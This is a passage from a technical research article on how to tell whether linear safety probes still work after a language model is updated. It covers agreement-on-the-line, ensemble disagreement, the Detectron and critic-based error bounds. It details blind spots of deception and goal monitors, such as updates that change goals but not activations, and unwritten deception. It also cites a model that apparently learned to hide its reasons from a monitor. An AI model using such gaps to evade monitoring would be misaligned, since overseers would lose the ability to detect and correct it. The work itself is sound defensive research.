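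The other repair recomputes the averages that the probe subtracts from the activations before scoring them. Half of the prompts behind the original averages were harmful. When Shire and Kim recomputed the averages on the new model with the same balanced set, the false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target, but it was 4.7 to 24 times the target when they used simulated traffic in which 1% of the prompts were harmful. The average of such traffic lies much closer to the benign prompts, so subtracting it pushes every score towards the harmful side. This repair therefore requires a reference set with the right mix of classes, which the owner of a goal probe would struggle to assemble.

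### What "known benign" could mean for a goal probe

The estimated-rate check and the threshold re-set both need known negative cases. For a goal probe, these are cases in which the updated model has no hidden aim.

One option is to measure how often the probe flags truthful answers, which is how *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures a lie detector's false-positive rate. This suits a lie detector because someone can check the answers against the facts. It is less suitable for a probe that looks for bad intentions. A model with bad intentions can mislead people by choosing which true things to mention, or answer truthfully while it waits for a better opportunity to act on them, so a flag on a truthful answer could be correct.

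Another option is to count a case as benign if the model's written reasoning shows no sign of a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this labels all unwritten deception as benign. The reference set would then include the cases for which a probe is most useful, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would miss them.

Ordinary requests, such as those for health tips, are the safest choice, but they may not reveal errors that the probe makes in situations closer to the ones it is meant to catch. Examples closer to those situations are harder to label reliably. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications more critically for applicants of some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording, so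 it isn't clear whether its summaries should be labelled benign or deceptive.

Re-setting the threshold treats every reference case as harmless, so it would suppress correct warnings if the updated model deceives in some of them. For a goal probe, it therefore seems wise to run the check but not to re-set the threshold automatically. If the flag rate on 1,000 reference cases rises from 1% to 4.8%, someone can read the 48 flagged transcripts before deciding that they are false alarms, although the text alone won't always show whether they are.

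A sharp drop in flags on benign cases is also a reason to suspect that the probe has stopped detecting deception, because the true-positive and false-positive rates moved in the same direction in all 11 damaged cells. But a steady flag rate doesn't show that detection is intact. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the false-positive rate stayed almost the same while detection fell by nearly five percentage points. That loss was small, but the check could miss a much larger one. If further training changed only how a model represents its own deception, scores on honest answers could stay the same even if the probe now missed every lie.

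## Agreement-on-the-line applied to a set of probes

The checks on benign scores need cases known to be benign, and they can miss a loss of detection. An operator with several probes for the same property can also measure how often the probes agree, which needs no labels. Two probes can agree and both be wrong, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when the data change, the accuracy of neural networks and the agreement between them often fall in almost the same way.

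### Two lines that nearly coincide

Agreement-on-the-line builds on a 2021 finding by Miller and colleagues. They tested many classifiers trained on the same data, such as the small photographs of CIFAR-10, on both ordinary photographs and a changed set, for example with artificial fog. If you plot each classifier's accuracy on the changed set against its accuracy on the ordinary one, the points often lie close to a straight line. You could use this line to predict any similar classifier's accuracy on the changed set from its ordinary accuracy, but fitting it takes labels for the changed images.

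The points fit a line best on the probit scale. The probit of a share p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 97.7% is about 2. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%.

Baek and colleagues made the same plot for agreement, which is the share of examples on which two networks give the same answer. Wherever accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

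Φ⁻¹(new accuracy of h) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy of h) + b

Φ⁻¹(new agreement of h and h′) = a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement of h and h′) + b

On a set of satellite images, for example, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.163 and −0.121. Of the six changed datasets where the points fitted a line well, only one had significantly different slopes (0.77 for accuracy and 0.84 for agreement).

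This is an empirical regularity, and Baek and colleagues see no obvious reason why it should hold. It is useful because anyone can fit the second line without labels and then use it in place of the first.

### Reading a probe's new accuracy off the line

When applied to probes, the method uses the old model's activations as the labelled data and the new model's activations as the unlabelled data, with a set of frozen probes in place of the networks. For example, an operator might have three probes, A, B and C, and know that A was 95% accurate on the old model.

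| | Old model | New model | Old probit | New probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of A and B | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.405 | 0.994 |
| Agreement of A and C | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.080 | 0.706 |
| Accuracy of A | 0.95 | unknown | 1.645 | unknown |

The slope is (0.994 − 0.706) / (1.405 − 1.080) = 0.89, and the intercept is 0.994 − 0.89 × 1.405 = −0.25. Probe A's new probit accuracy should be about 0.89 × 1.645 − 0.25 = 1.21, which is an accuracy of 89%.

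Baek and colleagues call this procedure ALine-S. With only two pairs, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in measured agreement. If the first pair's new agreement were 0.83 instead of 0.84, the estimate would be 87%, and if it were 0.85, 90%. Measuring agreement on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of about one point, so an error of that size is quite likely. The estimate also extrapolates, since 95% is above both old agreement rates.

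ALine-S uses a probe's agreement with the others only to fit the line. A second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses each pair's distance from the line. It writes one equation for every pair:

½[Φ⁻¹(new accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(new accuracy of h′)] = a · ½[Φ⁻¹(old accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(old accuracy of h′)] + Φ⁻¹(new agreement) − a · Φ⁻¹(old agreement)

If a pair lies exactly on the line, the last two terms add up to b, and the equation gives the same result as ALine-S. If the pair agrees less than the line predicts, the equation lowers the estimated average accuracy of those two probes. Each probe appears in several pairs, so the operator can solve for every probe's new accuracy at once, by least squares if there are more pairs than probes. A unique solution requires at least three probes, and the operator must know each probe's old accuracy.

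### How well it worked on neural networks

If the pairs don't fit the agreement line well, the accuracies probably don't fit a line well either, and the operator shouldn't trust the estimate. R² measures this fit as the share of the variation in new agreement that the line accounts for. Baek and colleagues counted values of at least 0.95 as strong.

| Changed data | R² of the agreement line | Error of ALine-D | Error of ATC |
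|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photos) | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photos) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photos) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

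Over the eight datasets where agreement-on-the-line held, ALine-D estimated accuracy with an average absolute error of 1.5 points. This was modestly better than the 1.9 points for average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that counts confident verdicts. ATC did worse than ALine-D mainly on networks with low accuracy. Using the new agreement itself as the estimate, without a line, gave average errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points.

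Baek and colleagues found that fewer than 15 networks were often enough for the method, and that adding more didn't always help. They also tried using checkpoints from a single training run as the population. Their accuracy estimates were then off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The same shortcut would take very little compute for a probe.

### Linear probes need the right kind of variety

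Baek and colleagues thought that the accuracy and agreement lines matched only for neural networks. When they trained linear classifiers on raw pixels, the classifiers' accuracies fell on the same line as the networks', but their agreements fell on a different line. Most probes are linear, so this result suggested that the method might not work for them.

A follow-up from the same university, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), had more encouraging results. The researchers trained linear probes on the frozen features of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and found matching lines only when the probes started from different random weights. Probes that saw their training examples in different orders, or that each saw a different 10% of the examples, gave a good linear fit but the wrong slope. The researchers also trained probes on two small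 language models to judge how one sentence relates to another, and estimated the probes' accuracy on a different dataset of sentence pairs.

| What differed between the probes | Corrupted photos, CLIP | Sentence pairs, GPT-2 Medium | Sentence pairs, OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 14.6% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Order of training examples | 37.0% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Subset of training examples | 35.9% | 5.3% | 8.6% |

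These errors are percentages of the true accuracy, so for a probe that is 90% accurate, a 5.9% error is about five percentage points, which is enough to hide a drop from 95% to 90%.

The choice mattered much less in the language-model columns, which are the closest evidence to the probes that monitor chatbots. On GPT-2 Medium, training subsets even did slightly better than random weights. Subsets may therefore still work for some language-model probes, despite the image results.

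When the probes are too alike, the method tends to overestimate accuracy, which is the more dangerous error. Such probes keep agreeing after the change, so the agreement line stays close to the diagonal, where old and new values are equal. In the example, suppose the agreements had fallen only from 0.92 to 0.91 and from 0.86 to 0.85. The estimate for probe A would be 94%, even if its true accuracy had fallen to 89%.

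Random initial weights, the most reliable source of variety, usually have no effect on a monitoring probe. The loss of a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on its weights is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, and training to convergence leads to the same weights from any starting point. Shire and Kim train their probes this way, running the optimiser for up to 2,000 iterations. Repeating that training from 100 random starts would produce 100 nearly identical probes, which would agree almost perfectly before and after any update.

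The CLIP probes avoided this because the researchers trained them by stochastic gradient descent and stopped at different times. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slowly along directions in which the training activations vary little, so some of the initial randomness probably survives there. That randomness makes little difference on the old data but could matter once an update moves activations along those directions. Stopping at different times also gave the probes a range of accuracies, without which the points would cluster instead of forming a line.

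An operator could use this method by training a few dozen extra probes on stored activations, starting from random weights and stopping early. The agreement and accuracy lines matched even for CLIP probes trained on ten examples per class, so a small set of labels may be enough. The deployed probe would need to lie on the same line as the early-stopped probes. Baek and colleagues' result with checkpoints makes that plausible, but nobody seems to have checked it for fully converged probes.

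### Subsets, layers and label sources

Researchers who train several probes for one task usually vary the training data. Shire and Kim's five probes for a given layer differ only in which 80% of the training prompts they used, and Duan's five differ in which 85% they used. Any two probes from the same set share most of their training data. The CLIP probes with the wrong slope shared far less, since each was trained on its own 10%.

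There is also a theoretical argument against using subsets. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studies a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the final linear layer, which is in effect a linear probe on random features. The paper analyzes changes in the spread of the inputs and measures disagreement as the squared difference between two outputs.

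If two probes read the same features and differ only in their training data, old and new disagreement don't follow a line. If the probes share training data but use different random features, the disagreements follow an exact line, provided there are more features than training examples and no penalty on the weights. With a penalty, the line is approximate. Its slope matches the slope for prediction error, but its intercept can differ, which contradicts the simple recipe. In the worked example, lowering the accuracy line's intercept by 0.2 would put probe A at 84% instead of 89%.

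For probes, the obvious way to vary the features is to read different layers. Duan has probes at six layers with five subsamples each, which makes 30 probes, or 435 pairs, for every monitor and model. But an update doesn't affect all layers equally, and in Duan's experiments QLoRA did most of its damage in the middle layers. Baek and colleagues tested all their networks on the same changed images, whereas probes at six layers are subject to six different shifts, so there is no particular reason for their accuracies to fall on a single line. In the 2024 follow-up, researchers saw a similar problem when they compared pretraining checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B without fine-tuning them for the task. Neither performance nor agreement followed a good line.

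An operator could vary the probes further by using different sources of labels. For a deception probe, some could be trained on contrasting instructions, some on model organisms and some on observed behaviour. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instruction pair explained most of the variation in performance, which suggests that such probes would differ a lot, though they might not differ in the way the method needs.

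A simplified model makes the problem visible. Suppose the activations of honest and deceptive cases form two round normal clouds with standard deviation 1, and the centre of each lies 2 units from the midpoint between them. A probe with its boundary through the midpoint then has accuracy

Φ(2 · cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the probe's weights and the line joining the two centres. A probe that is 30° off has an accuracy of 95.8%. Now let an update rotate the line between the centres by 30°, which is within the range that Tsatsos measured.

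If the probes' errors in direction are random, they are nearly at right angles to this rotation, because the space has thousands of dimensions. The update multiplies every probe's probit accuracy by about cos 30° = 0.87, so all the probes lie on one line, and those that started at 95.8% end at about 93%. But if probes from one label source tilt towards the rotation and probes from another tilt away from it, the first group rises to 97.7% and the second falls to 84.1%. No single line can describe both groups, because they started with the same accuracy.

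Real activations don't form round clouds, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, based on the calculation, it seems better for probes to differ in many small, random ways than in a few large, systematic ones. If an operator uses several label sources, fitting a separate line for each would be safer.

### Would agreement have caught the measured damage?

In the Mistral-7B update that raised false positives from 1% to 15%, nearly all the harm came from a change in the scores' position and spread, which barely affected AUROC. In theory, agreement can detect a shift that affects all the probes equally. Suppose three probes, A, B and C, have normally distributed scores on benign prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between A and B and 0.8 between A and C. An update then adds the same amount to every score, enough to raise each probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

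More prompts now score close to the threshold, where small differences between probes lead to different verdicts. Agreement between A and B falls from 99.3% to 94.1%, and between A and C from 98.8% to 88.3%. The line through these two pairs gives an estimated false-positive rate of about 9%, which is too low but would still set off an alarm. If the two pairs had the same correlation, as probes trained on random subsets roughly would, their points would coincide and the operator couldn't fit a line.

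On prompts known to be benign, the operator could count the probe's flags instead of using agreement. Agreement is more useful on unlabelled traffic, but there it estimates overall accuracy, which can rise even when the probe catches fewer harmful prompts. After Mistral's instruction-tuned model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe detected half as many harmful prompts. Yet assuming 1% of prompts are harmful, the probe's accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.3%, because it also raised far fewer false alarms. An evaluation set with more harmful prompts would reduce this problem, but the owner of a goal probe may not know how to assemble one.

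### When the line fails, and when the check fails too

An operator who sees an R² of 0.9 for the agreement line should discard the estimate, even though many fields would consider that a strong correlation. The 2024 follow-up lists ten sets of images corrupted by noise or blur for which the line's R² was between 0.85 and 0.93. ALine-D's estimates for these sets were off by 35% to 74% of the true accuracy. ATC was more accurate in all ten cases, with errors of 13% to 43%.

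R² is also weak evidence of a linear relationship when there are few probes. A line always fits two pairs perfectly. Five probes give ten pairs, but each probe appears in four of them, so one odd probe can create a false linear trend or hide a real one.

A more serious problem is that agreement can fit a line when accuracy doesn't. Baek and colleagues never saw this clearly in their main experiments, where both linear fits failed together on the tissue slides and the wildlife camera images. Lee, Moniri and colleagues did see it when they trained their simpler models on tissue slides from one hospital and tested them on slides from another. Disagreement followed a line, but prediction error had no clear linear trend. The same happened with corrupted versions of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels. Disagreement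 can't reveal such a change because it doesn't depend on the labels.

This danger is limited for a harmful-prompt probe, because the operator can test the procedure on stored prompts by comparing the estimated accuracy with the true one. For a goal probe, the update may have changed the labels but not the activations. Every pair of probes would then agree exactly as often as before, R² would be 1, and the estimated accuracy wouldn't change. The procedure would also miss errors that all the probes share.

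No published study appears to have tried agreement-on-the-line on probes after a model update, although researchers who study probes know of the idea. Duan cites Baek and colleagues, and *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) also cites a 2025 paper by Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter on the theory of agreement-on-the-line in linear models with Gaussian data. But neither Duan's experiments nor Shire and Kim's comparison of label-free checks includes an agreement test.

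The missing experiment would take little work for harmful prompts, because Duan's benchmark already has several probes for each monitor and layer, twelve kinds of update, and labels that remain valid after the updates. Someone could add early-stopped probes with random initial weights, fit the agreement lines, and compare the estimates with the measured accuracy, checking in particular how often a high R² accompanies a bad estimate. Until someone does this, a sharp fall in agreement is a good reason to re-check a probe, but an estimated accuracy of 89% isn't enough reason to keep using it.

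## Disagreement within an ensemble of probes

Agreement-on-the-line relies on a linear pattern that nobody has checked for probes after a model update. Even without that pattern, disagreement supports the weaker conclusion that when two probes give different verdicts on the same case, one of them must be wrong.

### A minimum error but no maximum

Suppose two probes for harmful prompts disagree on 60 of 1,000 prompts. Each disputed prompt is either harmful or benign, so exactly one probe is wrong about it. The two probes therefore make at least 60 mistakes between them, and their average error rate is at least 3%. In general,

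average error = ½ · (disagreement rate) + (share of cases that both get wrong)

The operator can measure the disagreement rate without labels, but not the share of cases that both probes get wrong. That share could be anything from zero to all the cases on which the probes agree, so if they disagree on 6% of cases, their average error could be anywhere from 3% to 97%. The table shows how much shared mistakes matter for two probes that are each wrong 10% of the time.

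| Cases that both probes get wrong | Disagreement rate | Minimum average error it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | 0% |

Disagreement between probes sets a minimum on their average error rate, and adding probes can raise that minimum. If three of ten probes flag a prompt and seven don't, at least three are wrong. But if all ten miss the same attack, they agree, so the minimum doesn't include that error. The minimum also applies only to the average across probes, so the deployed probe could be right about every disputed case.

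When harmful prompts are rare, the overall disagreement rate can be low even if two probes disagree on most of the prompts that either one flags. Suppose at least one probe flags 200 of 10,000 prompts, and both flag only 80 of those. They disagree on just 1.2% of all prompts, but one of them is wrong on each of those 120 prompts, which make up 60% of the flagged ones. The disagreement rate is therefore more informative as a share of the prompts that at least one probe flags.

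Unlike most label-free results, the minimum error implied by disagreement also holds for goal probes after an update. Whatever the updated model intends, it can't be both deceptive and honest in the same case, so if two probes for the same property disagree, one of them is wrong. This doesn't hold for probes that target different properties. A lie detector and a detector of hidden plans could disagree about a scheming model's truthful answer and both be right.

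### When disagreement equals error

Disagreement can be a much better guide to error than this minimum suggests. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained many copies of an image classifier and compared them in pairs. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, copies that differed only in their initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. Copies trained on different images had an average error of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4% of the test images.

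Their explanation is that the ensemble is calibrated. For probes, this means that for every value of q, among the prompts that a share q of the ensemble flags, a share q is actually harmful.

Now draw two probes at random from a large ensemble and run them on the prompts that a share q of it flags. They disagree if one flags the prompt and the other doesn't, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

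Of the same prompts, a share q is harmful, and a single random probe misses each of these with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q is benign, and the probe flags each with probability q. Its error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every q, the two rates are also equal over the whole dataset.

For prompts that 70% of the probes flag, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 42% if 70% of those prompts are harmful. If an update changes the activations so that only 20% of the prompts in this group are harmful, the disagreement rate is still 42%, but the error rate rises to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62%.

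The condition is also hard to meet with the usual kind of probe. Logistic-regression probes trained to convergence are practically identical whatever their seed, so either all of them flag a prompt or none do, and such an ensemble is calibrated only if it never makes a mistake.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether the ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels you could measure the error directly. They also show that expected disagreement is the error rate that the ensemble's own probabilities predict, so it is a form of confidence estimate, and an update can make it inaccurate in the same way as average confidence.

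Their experiments support the objection. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and it was much worse on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the published version of their paper.

The equality between disagreement and error sometimes holds under shift. When Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another, it held approximately for pretrained networks in all but three combinations. Kirsch and Gal found that error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, although calibration couldn't explain why. A rise in disagreement among probes is therefore a reasonable warning that their error has risen, but the disagreement rate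 isn't a trustworthy estimate of that error.

### Training probes to disagree

The members of a standard ensemble may hardly disagree even when their accuracy falls. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a network that detects cancer in images of lymph-node tissue, with 93% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals and 81% on images from a new one. A test based on disagreement within a standard ensemble detected the change in only 13% of trials with 50 images each.

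The Detectron test searches for disagreement between classifiers. If the old data determine how a classifier should treat the new data, it should be hard to find another classifier that fits the old data equally well but gives different answers on the new data. With probes, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Run a batch of n unlabelled prompts through the updated model and record the frozen probe's verdicts.
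2. Train a new probe on the old labelled activations together with the new activations, giving each new activation the opposite of the frozen probe's verdict as its label. Weight each new example by 1/(n + 1), so that contradicting the whole batch is worth less than getting one more old example right.
3. Remove the prompts on which the new probe contradicts the frozen one, and train another probe on the rest. Stop after five probes and record the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicted.
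4. Repeat this about 100 times with batches of unused activations from the old model. Raise an alarm if the share for the updated model is higher than in 95% of these runs.

Training a linear probe takes little computation, so the hundred repetitions would be affordable. The test assumes covariate shift.

D3M (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier whose last layer learns a distribution over possible weights instead of a single set. The monitor samples many sets of weights, compares each set's predictions with the average prediction, and records the largest disagreement rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with rates from old data. The operator doesn't have to keep the old training data or train anything after deployment.

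| Test, with 50 new examples | New CIFAR-style photos | Lymph-node images | Heart-disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 74% | 13% | 32% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 68% | 82% | 64% |
| Black-box shift detection | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| D3M | 74% | 99% | 69% |

These are detection rates for shifts that lowered performance. The entropy test uses the ensemble's averaged probabilities instead of its verdicts, and its much better result on the lymph-node images suggests that operators should keep their probes' scores as well as their verdicts. D3M's results are less impressive than they look, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 10% false alarms, while the Detectron figures they list are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. D3M's detection rate on the heart-disease records also varied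 widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

A monitor should also avoid raising alarms when the model's performance has not dropped. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on later records. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures that included other ages, performance fell and D3M detected the change.

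### Linear probes can disagree almost at will

A linear probe that reads activations of 4,096 numbers can generally reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. An operator with 2,000 old labelled prompts and 500 new ones could therefore train a probe that fits all the old labels but disagrees with the frozen probe on every new prompt.

A new classifier flexible enough to contradict the probe on every prompt from the drifted model could also do so on 500 unused prompts from the old model. Every run would then show 100% disagreement, and the Detectron would never raise an alarm. Ginsberg and colleagues saw this happen when they trained large networks for too long. They recommend stopping training early, when the new classifiers contradict the original one on about half of the unused old data.

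Early stopping or a larger training set could cause the opposite problem, because an update makes old and new activations easy for the new probe to tell apart. In the nine-prompt example, the scores ran from −2 to 7, and the frozen probe flagged the three prompts that scored at least 4. Suppose each activation also has a third number, which is always 0 in the old model and 10 in the updated one, and the frozen probe does not use it. The update then does not change the frozen probe's scores or which prompts it flags.

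A new probe could have the same weights as the frozen probe, except for a weight of 1 on the third number. It would give every old prompt the same score as before, but add 10 to every score on the updated model. It would then flag all nine prompts and disagree with the frozen probe on six of them. Another probe, with a weight of −1 on the third number, would flag none of the nine and disagree with the frozen probe on the other three. For every prompt, one of the two new probes would therefore disagree with the frozen probe, even though the update did no harm.

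Real updates move activations less neatly, but activation space has thousands of directions, and a probe can probably use one of them to separate old activations from new ones after almost any fine-tuning. D3M should be somewhat less sensitive, because it samples plausible weights instead of searching for the most contradictory ones. But the old labels barely constrain the weights in directions where old activations hardly vary, so the sampled weights will differ there, and a harmless shift in such a direction can make the sampled probes disagree.

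Nguyen and colleagues' theory predicts this problem. The more flexible the class of models, the more shifts count as deterioration by their disagreement-based definition. A linear model with 4,096 inputs and a few thousand training examples is flexible in this sense, even though they mention linear models as an example of a simple class.

An operator might get a better baseline by running the test on quantized copies of the old model as well as on unused data from it. Quantization caused no operational failures in Duan's benchmark, so these copies are examples of updates after which probes usually still work. The alarm would then go off only if disagreement were easier to find than after a typical harmless update. Nobody seems to have tried this, and quantization changes activations so little that harmless fine-tuning might still set off the alarm.

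### Bounding the error with a critic

Trained disagreement can also give an upper limit on error, if one accepts an assumption about the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it on new data. The disagreement discrepancy is

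Δ = (disagreement rate on new data) − (disagreement rate on old data)

If the critic always gave the true label, its disagreement with the original classifier would be the same thing as the classifier's error. The new error would then equal the old error plus Δ. Nobody has such a critic, but the trained one maximises Δ on purpose, whereas the true labels don't depend on which classifier someone happens to be testing. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the trained critic's Δ is at least as large as the Δ for the true labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

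new error ≤ old error + Δ + √[(n_old + 4·n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new)]

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of held-out examples and the last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose a frozen probe was wrong on 5% of old prompts, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of old prompts and 12% of new ones. Before the allowance for sampling, the probe's error on new prompts is at most 5 + (12 − 2) = 15%. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and δ = 1%, the allowance adds nearly 11 points, raising the limit to about 26%. With 10,000 of each, the limit is about 18%.

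Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. The critics they used were linear classifiers that read either all the features from a network's last hidden layer or only the network's outputs, so they were very similar to probes.

| Method | Error limit or estimate at least as high as the true error | Average distance from the true error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 17% of tests | 10 points |
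| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | 30% | 7 points |
| Critic that reads the outputs | 99% | 15 points |
| Critic that reads all features | 100% | 28 points |

The confidence methods gave closer estimates on average but were usually too optimistic. For a safety monitor, a cautious upper limit on the error would often be more useful, unless it is too high to be informative.

A critic that reads a probe's full activations would probably give a useless limit. If the frozen probe flags 6% of prompts and the update lets a critic flag everything in the new model without changing its verdicts on old prompts, Δ is 94 points. A critic that reads only the probe's output is too restricted. The probe has only one score, so a linear critic can do little more than move the threshold or reverse the verdicts. It couldn't represent a rotation that makes the probe rank prompts badly.

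An intermediate option might work, such as a critic whose inputs are the scores of ten different probes or the activations along the few dozen directions in which they vary most. Rosenfeld and Garg found that using fewer such directions brought the limit closer to the true error, but using too few put the limit below the true error. The owner of a harmful-prompt probe could use stored labels from past updates to choose how many directions to use, but the owner of a goal probe could only reuse that number and hope it suits the goal probe too.

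Realignment may make the critic's result less trustworthy. When Rosenfeld and Garg used networks trained to make old and new data look alike, the limit computed from the outputs held in only 75% of tests, because the training had removed differences that a critic needs. Realigning a model's activations also makes new data resemble old data, though by matching prompts, so it seems safer to run the critic on activations before realignment.

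Like agreement-on-the-line, the Detectron, D3M and the critic cannot detect an update that changes a model's goals but not its activations. After such an update, the upper limit on a goal probe's error could be wrong by any amount.

### Which probes make different mistakes?

Ordinary disagreement is still the cheapest alarm, and its value depends on how many mistakes the probes share.

Training each probe on different examples adds more variety to an ensemble than changing the random seed, especially if the sets of examples don't overlap. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained each of their probes on a separate set of 500 responses from Gemma-3-1B, which a text classifier had labelled as toxic or not. The probes' weight vectors had low cosine similarity, but this doesn't show that the probes make different mistakes, because the weights may differ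 mostly in directions where the activations barely vary.

Wehner and Fritz then fine-tuned the model and tested two probes that were not used in the fine-tuning and two that were retrained on the new activations. The text classifier could supply fresh labels because the labels describe the model's responses.

| Fine-tuning | Toxic responses, before → after | AUROC of old held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
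|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, with a text classifier choosing the preferred answers | 23% → 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference training, with one probe choosing them | 23% → 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training, with ten probes choosing them | 23% → 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation of toxic comments | 22% → 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |

The first and last rows are closest to an ordinary update, since no probe influenced the training. The old probes still ranked responses very well after the imitation training, but less well after the preference training. Retraining recovered nearly all the lost performance in Duan's experiments, but it made the probes worse in the first row here, possibly because the new model produced fewer toxic responses to learn from. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy.

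They conclude that a diverse set of probes adds little when retraining is possible. This leaves open whether diversity helps an operator who can't retrain because they have no fresh labels. The AUROC figures also don't show whether the two held-out probes failed on the same responses, and a disagreement alarm depends on whether they did.

Probes that read different layers may vary less than they seem to. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied probes that detect false statements in three models with about 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the signal came from one direction, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and it was present across a continuous band of layers. Removing that direction reduced detection to chance. A plain logistic regression performed about as well as, or better than, twelve more elaborate designs. If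 a deception signal is similar, probes with different designs or from neighbouring layers will rely on the same direction, and an update that disturbs it could break them all in the same way.

Where in the text a probe reads may matter more. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), common typing errors cut the detection rate of single-position probes by 12 points at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the disturbance was at the mistyped word and faded quickly over the following tokens. Reading at a later token reduced the loss to 0.6 points, so probes at the two positions would often have disagreed about the mistyped prompts. In that experiment the input changed but the model didn't. Shire and Kim's results suggest that position matters after model updates too, because the direction in which their probes failed apparently depended on where they read. Two probes that fail in opposite directions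 should disagree much more often after the update.

None of these variations removes mistakes that come from the labels. Suppose an operator trains ten deception probes on the same contrasting instructions, but varies the layers, positions and examples. All ten may learn to detect an instruction to deceive. If the updated model starts to deceive without being instructed to, every probe may classify the model as honest, which would make their disagreement rate zero.

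Probes trained on different label sources, such as instructions, model organisms and observed behaviour, are more likely to disagree in this situation. But they may also disagree often before the update. Natarajan and colleagues' default instruction pair produced a probe that did worse than guessing on one set of lies, so a better probe would often have contradicted it on the original model. If two probes disagree on 20% of cases even before the update, their average error is already at least 10%. A rise in disagreement from 20% to 23% would also be harder to notice than a rise from 1% to 4%.

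Before choosing an ensemble, the operator can use old labelled data to measure how often the probes are wrong on the same cases. Two probes that are each wrong on 10% of cases should both be wrong on about 1% if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on 8%, the second probe adds little. Low overlap on the old data doesn't guarantee low overlap after the update, which could introduce a new mistake that all the probes share.

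When disagreement rises and only a few fresh labels can be collected, the disputed cases are good ones to label. As the Detectron's classifiers removed disputed images, accuracy on the remaining images rose, so the disputed ones contained more than their share of errors. For a goal probe, someone could start by reading the disputed transcripts, but should also sample some on which all the probes agree, because mistakes shared by every probe can only occur there.

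## Monitoring the distribution of activations

An operator who has both versions of a model can measure directly how far an update moved its activations by running the same prompts through each. Comparing the verdicts of several probes detects such changes only indirectly. The direct measurement requires no labels, and could in principle serve every probe that reads the same layer. But a large movement can leave a probe's scores unchanged, while a smaller one can make its threshold useless.

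### Five ways to measure drift

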